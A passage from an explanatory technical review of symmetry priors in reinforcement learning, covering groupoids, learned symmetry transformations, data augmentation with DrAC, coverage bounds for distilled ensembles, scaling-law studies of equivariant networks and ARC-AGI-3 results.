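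*Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) replaces the group with a *groupoid*, a set of reversible transformations that each apply only between particular states. For example, two rooms can be mirror images in a building that has no overall symmetry. The agent looks for such matches as it explores and shares what it learns between the matching states. In large or crowded environments with many partial symmetries, it learned faster than standard Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action.

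### Learning how the symmetry acts

With a tilted camera, the designer knows the symmetry group but not how it changes the image. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns this from recorded robot data. Each record contains an image, a command, the next image and the reward. The method compresses the images, converts images and commands into internal descriptions, rotates these with fixed matrices and converts them back. It trains a second network to distinguish the transformed records from real ones, and trains the transformations to make this difficult. The reward stays the same, so a transformed command has to fit both its transformed images and the original reward.

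Transformed records can look realistic without behaving like rotations. The method therefore adds penalties to ensure that a turn of 0° changes nothing, that opposite turns cancel, and that two turns in succession have the same effect as one turn by the sum of their angles. The last condition does not follow from the other two. If a turn by angle θ added sin θ to a number, a turn of 0° would add nothing and opposite turns would cancel, but two quarter-turns would add 2 in total, while a half-turn would add 0.

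Liu and colleagues then trained robots to imitate demonstrations of four tasks. The table shows success rates for an ordinary policy, one that used the hand-designed symmetry from the 2022 study of tilted cameras, and one that used the learned transformations. The two symmetric policies averaged their commands over 16 transformations, while the ordinary policy did no averaging.

| Task | Ordinary | Hand-designed | *MIRROR* |
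|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 71.4% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| Drawer closing | 88.1% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| Cube dropping | 80.6% | 80.9% | 90.3% |
| Hammer lifting | 81.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Average | 80.5% | 79.3% | 85.1% |

The learned transformations clearly helped with the cube and the hammer but made almost no difference to opening drawers. The hand-designed symmetry slightly lowered the average, whereas in 2022 it had helped. The two results are compatible because the 2022 agents learned from rewards and had equivariant layers, while the policy with hand-designed symmetry here imitated demonstrations and averaged its outputs.

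The simulated tests used the same four tasks as the training data. The researchers also trained a version in simulation on height maps and object outlines, then ran it on a real arm without further training. It succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts. This tests transfer from simulation to reality, not transfer to a new orientation.

The designer still has to name the symmetry group, and the recorded data has to include scenes that differ by its transformations. If every scene has the same orientation, the second network has no rotated scenes to compare with, and the learned transformations may end up changing nothing. *MIRROR* is therefore unreliable when every training drawer faces the same way and the test drawers do not, even though a correct symmetry prior would help most in that case.

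## Can data augmentation, more training levels or larger models give the same gain?

A designer who knows an environment's symmetry can leave the network unconstrained and put the symmetry into the training data. Suppose the agent stores each step as (s, a, r, s′), where action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. Data augmentation adds the step

(gs, ga, r, gs′)

for every transformation g in the group. In the small maze, the first move up also yields the matching first move on each of the three turned maps. In a group-invariant environment these moves would have exactly those results, so an agent that learns from stored experience can use them as if it had made them itself.

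### Why the learned symmetry is approximate

Augmentation gives the network examples of the symmetry but doesn't enforce it. In the symmetric CartPole layer, the two rows of weights were always exact negatives of each other. An ordinary layer trained on mirrored data might end up with −3 in one row and 2.9 in the other. The agent would then choose opposite pushes in most pairs of mirrored states, but could choose the same push in both when the two pushes have almost equal scores.

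The error can be larger in states unlike any in the training data. Weltevrede and colleagues note that augmentation may make a network invariant only on the kind of data it trained on. A group with infinitely many rotations adds another source of error, because training can include only some of them. In Hongbo Wang's tests, rotating the data through the full circle gave an ordinary model most of the benefit of an equivariant one, while rotating it through half the circle gave far less.

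When data augmentation rotates the pictures, it must rotate the actions too. If the designer rotates a maze by 90 degrees but keeps the recorded action "up", the agent learns to walk into the edge of the board. If the agent also trains on real rotated mazes, it gets contradictory examples of how to act on the same picture.

### Penalising changes in the policy

Even a harmless alteration, such as a change of colour, can cause trouble in PPO, which collects experience with its current policy, π_old, and then uses each batch for several updates. To allow for changes in the policy during these updates, it weights each action by the ratio

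π(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1. One earlier method replaced s with an altered picture f(s) in the numerator only. If the agent gives an action a probability of 0.8 in the original picture and 0.2 in the altered one, the ratio starts at 0.25, although the policy has not changed. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows that this error can be arbitrarily large. Using the altered picture in both the numerator and the denominator is also wrong, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original.

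Their method, DrAC, applies PPO's usual objective to the original pictures and subtracts two penalties:

J = J_PPO − α [ KL(π(· | s), π(· | f(s))) + (V(s) − V(f(s)))² ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are equal. If two actions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the original picture and 0.5 each in the altered one, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the estimated values for the two pictures are 5 and 4, the second penalty is 1. The researchers set α to 0.1. Training treats the outputs for the original picture as fixed targets and adjusts only the outputs for the altered one.

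These penalties teach invariance, so they would push an agent in the small maze to go up in every turned copy. To teach equivariance, the first penalty would have to compare π(a | s) with π(ga | gs), much as *Reflex* does for mirror images.

Raileanu and colleagues tried eight data augmentations, including cropping, flips, rotations and colour changes, on all 16 Procgen games. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. Their UCB-DrAC method chooses among the augmentations during training. The table shows average scores relative to PPO, with PPO set at 100.

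| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Best alteration for each game, no penalties | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, random choice of alteration | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

UCB-DrAC's average gain on new levels was about twice its average gain on training levels, but a few games strongly influence these averages. In the median game, UCB-DrAC improved on PPO by 18.5% on new levels and 2.3% on training levels. The results in the two rows that use the best alteration for each game are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose that alteration using scores on new levels.

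The penalties mattered most when the alterations were drastic. When the researchers turned the pictures in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot grey or passed them through random filters, agents without the penalties did much worse than plain PPO, while agents with them did as well or better.

Cropping was the best alteration in about half of the games, and rotation was best only in CaveFlyer. In that game, an agent that always used rotation averaged 8.2 on the training levels, compared with 6.8 for PPO and 5.7 for UCB-DrAC. UCB-DrAC matched the best alteration on average, but not in CaveFlyer. This weakens one piece of evidence for the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer, because its advantage over augmentation in CaveFlyer was measured against UCB-DrAC. An agent that always trained on rotated pictures would probably have been a stronger baseline.

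Other methods soon overtook UCB-DrAC on Procgen. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it the "previous state-of-the-art". Raileanu and colleagues report that combining augmentation with a method that favours training levels the agent can still learn from raised the gain over PPO to 76%.

### Seeing only some of the rotations

Training data often cover only part of a symmetry. Weltevrede and colleagues analyse an agent that must handle every transformation in a group G but trains only on those in a *subgroup* B, a smaller group contained in G. In their example, a simulated robot arm must move its hand to a goal. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, and the arm always starts in the same pose relative to the goal. The same joint movements work from every position, so the best policy is invariant. The agent trains with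 the shoulder at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which correspond to the rotation group C4, and is tested at any angle.

To measure how well B covers G, they use

κ = max over g in G of [ min over b in B of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖ ],

where ψ(g) is the matrix that applies g to a state. The norm is the largest distance between the two places to which the matrices can send the same vector of length 1. For each rotation in the test, the formula finds the closest one in training, and κ is the distance in the worst case.

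If two rotations of the plane differ by an angle θ, they move a point at distance 1 from the centre to positions 2 sin(θ/2) apart. With C4, a test angle can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest training angle, so κ = 2 sin 22.5° ≈ 0.77. When training includes the whole group, κ is zero.

The researchers use κ to bound the performance of networks that learn by *policy distillation*. After an agent (the teacher) has finished training, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce its outputs on a fixed set of states. In the theory, it does this by minimising the average of

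(π_student(s) − π_teacher(s))².

An *ensemble* consists of N such students that start from different random weights, and its output is the average of theirs. If J* is the best possible return on the test tasks and J is the ensemble's return, then with high probability

J* − J ≤ K (κC₁ + C₂/√N), where K = L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))].

The numbers L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the student's action can change in response to a small change in what they depend on. C₁ and C₂ depend mainly on the network design and the training data. The proof has four steps:

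1. Every state that the best policy visits in a test task is a rotated version of a training state. The teacher is optimal on the training tasks by assumption, and the students match it there. The correct action in the test state is therefore the one the students have learned for the training state.
2. An earlier theorem covers an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks that trains on every transformation in B. Single networks may not be exactly invariant under B, but the average of the ensemble is, even in states it has never seen. Under a rotation outside B, its output changes by at most κC₁.
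3. A finite ensemble of N students differs from the infinite one by at most C₂/√N, with high probability.
4. The smoothness limits convert these errors in the action into a loss of return, which gives the factor K.

Going from one student to 100 divides the second term of this bound by ten but leaves the first unchanged, so within the bound, adding students cannot make up for missing rotations.

The bound's assumptions are very strict, since they require γL_T(1 + L_π) to be less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and a small change in the state carries over to the next state at full size (L_T = 1), L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to the state. The experiments are therefore a better guide to practice. This table shows average returns in the robot-arm task over 20 runs, with κ calculated from the formula for plane rotations.

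| Training angles | κ | Students | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Adding students and adding training angles both improved performance on unseen angles, while the training return hardly changed. One student with eight training angles did better than 100 students with four. The experiment did not include a network with built-in symmetry, but a network exactly invariant to rotation would earn the same return at every angle after training at just one.

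### Variety without symmetry

Extra data helped even when it was not symmetric. In another version of the task, the arm started in a different pose at each of the four training positions, so the tasks were no longer rotated copies of one another. A student that learned from the teacher's runs on these tasks scored 0.39 in the test. Adding runs with every pose at every position, which restored the C4 symmetry, raised the score to 0.48. Adding runs from random poses gave 0.49. Both scores were far below the training returns of about 1.1.

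Weltevrede and colleagues also used Four Rooms, a gridworld in which no obvious symmetry links the training tasks to the new ones. The teacher trained with PPO for 8 million steps and began its episodes by exploring, so that it would meet a wider range of states. It scored 0.92 on training tasks and 0.74 on new ones.

The researchers distilled the teacher into students using three sets of states, two of which were more varied than the states the teacher would normally visit. Students trained on the more varied sets scored better on new tasks, and an ensemble of ten students did better than a single student whichever set was used. With one of the sets, a single student scored 0.72 on new tasks and an ensemble scored 0.84. The ensembles still scored about 0.92 on the training tasks. An ensemble trained on the exploration states significantly outperformed the teacher on new tasks, and collecting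 its data took only about 12% more steps than the teacher's training.

Varied data did not help when the students had poor examples to copy. In some tests, the students saw only recorded actions, without the teacher's action probabilities. They did much worse when half the data came from a policy that explored without trying to reach the goal, because they copied its actions too.

In Four Rooms, the ensemble scored higher on unseen tasks and the same in training. These are also the results claimed for the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer, so they do not by themselves show that symmetry is responsible.

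### Symmetries that agents learn unaided

An agent may also pick up a symmetry without any augmentation. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, in a maze with six successive forks. DQN is a *value-based* method, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. PPO is a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Both agents saw the maze from above and learned to solve it, and their networks differed only in the output layers.

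The researchers recorded each network's internal activity at every position in the maze and measured how similar the activity was between pairs of positions. They looked at pairs that were equivalent under a homomorphism, like the mirror-image cells A and B in Ravindran and Barto's grid (2.4% of all pairs), and pairs that had the same best action (30%).

DQN's network activity was similar for equivalent positions, while PPO's was similar for positions with the same best action. This is probably because DQN learns values, and equivalent positions have the same value. PPO also learns values to aid training, but here the policy had more influence on the network's internal representation.

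DQN also differs from PPO in that it reuses old data. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained a third agent, SARSA, which learns values but does not reuse old data. Its activity resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective is the cause. In CartPole and Pong, too, only DQN's activity was more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs, though the effect in Pong was slight.

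The researchers then tested transfer between three Atari games. Each agent trained on one game for 10 million steps, then was given new output layers and trained on another, so this was not a zero-shot test. The table shows how much training on the first game changed the agent's average return over three runs in the second, compared with starting from scratch.

| First game → second game | DQN | PPO |
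|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Breakout → Pong | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | −5.9 | −4.2 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | +0.9 | +1.1 |

DQN transferred better than PPO in four of the six cases, but most of its gains are no larger than the spread in the scores. Its one loss was in Pong, where training on Space Invaders first halved its return. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the mirror symmetry runs left to right in Space Invaders and top to bottom in Pong, which might explain that loss. But Breakout also has left-to-right symmetry, and training on it first slightly improved DQN's return in Pong.

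The researchers describe the link between learned symmetry and transfer as a correlation. They suggest testing it by training PPO with an extra objective that encourages the same internal symmetry. They did not test for equivariance, where the internal description changes in step with the state.

A large language model's use of a symmetry can depend on how the problem is presented. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to navigate a smaller maze described in text. Its internal activity was similar for positions with the same best action, however they described the maze. When they drew the maze as a tree diagram, the activity also reflected the maze's symmetry more than distance along the tree of forks could explain. This was not the case when they listed the maze's connections.

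### More training levels

If the level generator has no preferred direction, an ordinary agent can learn the symmetry by training on more levels, as the shrinking advantage of Equivariant MuZero suggested. When levels take little effort to generate, this may be easier than designing a symmetric network. It also shows the agent new layouts, which rotating existing levels cannot do.

Training on more levels does not give the same gain if the generator favours one direction. If every training drawer faces the same way, κ is as large with a million drawers as with ten. An agent without a symmetry prior then needs either rotated data or a changed generator. On a real robot, the extra training tasks can also take a lot of labour, because people may have to rearrange each scene by hand.

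### The case for scale

The broader argument against hand-built structure is that larger models can learn it themselves. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) cites Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argues that methods with built-in knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation. Equivariant networks are also harder to scale, because their specialised operations are complex and run inefficiently on standard hardware. Prominent recent models of protein folding and molecular shape do not use equivariance. The Procgen result, in which a larger network nearly matched the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer, is also consistent with this argument.

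To test this, researchers measure how a network's error falls as they spend more computation, C, on training it. The relationship is often close to a power law,

error = F / C^γ,

where F and the exponent γ are constants (this γ is unrelated to the discount factor). If two designs have the same exponent, the ratio between their errors never changes, however large they become. If one design has an exponent of 0.3 and the other 0.2, the ratio doubles with every thousandfold increase in computation. If scale made symmetry unnecessary, the ordinary network would need to have the larger exponent, or the two errors would have to converge in some other way.

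Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers to predict the movements of colliding objects, one ordinary and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. The equivariant transformer's error was lower by a similar factor across a thousandfold range of computation.

They also varied the amount of distinct training data while keeping the computation fixed. The equivariant network needed less data than the ordinary network, but augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network could pass over the data enough times. The equivariant network still made better use of computation. However, they measured computation in theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time.

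Ngo and Ravanbakhsh later found that the advantage could grow with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They compared an unconstrained network with three that used rotation symmetry in increasingly detailed ways. The exponent was larger for the more detailed designs, so the gap widened as computation increased. This held whether they measured computation in theoretical operations or in hours on identical hardware.

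Using the symmetry without building it into the network did not produce the same benefit. Adding a training penalty for errors on rotated molecules did not match an equivariant design. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated inputs lowered its error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged.

Symmetry alone cannot explain the differences between exponents. Within the most detailed design, the exponent improved when the researchers allowed more complex geometric features, even though every version had the same rotational symmetry built in. The largest networks had to fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the trend might not continue for the largest AI models.

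These two studies counter the claim that scale always makes built-in symmetry unnecessary, but they don't settle the question for reinforcement learning. Their networks learned from fixed datasets with correct answers, on problems with exact, known symmetries, and were tested on new examples of the same kind. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, has to find its own training data, and its environment may be only partly symmetric.

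### Unfamiliar games

Some general-purpose AI models now do well in games that are new to them, which is broader transfer than handling rotated copies or new levels. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

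A model that does this has to work out new rules and goals as it plays, which requires much more than recognising a rotated maze. A symmetry prior would be hard to build for such a test, because the designer would have to know in advance how each game's observations and actions change under each transformation.

However, the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not come from a controlled comparison of architectures. The models tested in March and November may differ in size, training data, training methods and network design, and any of these could have contributed to the improvement. The test setup also affects the score, as Astra scored almost 30 points higher with the adapted one. Measuring the effect of a symmetry prior at this scale would require training two models that differ only in that prior.
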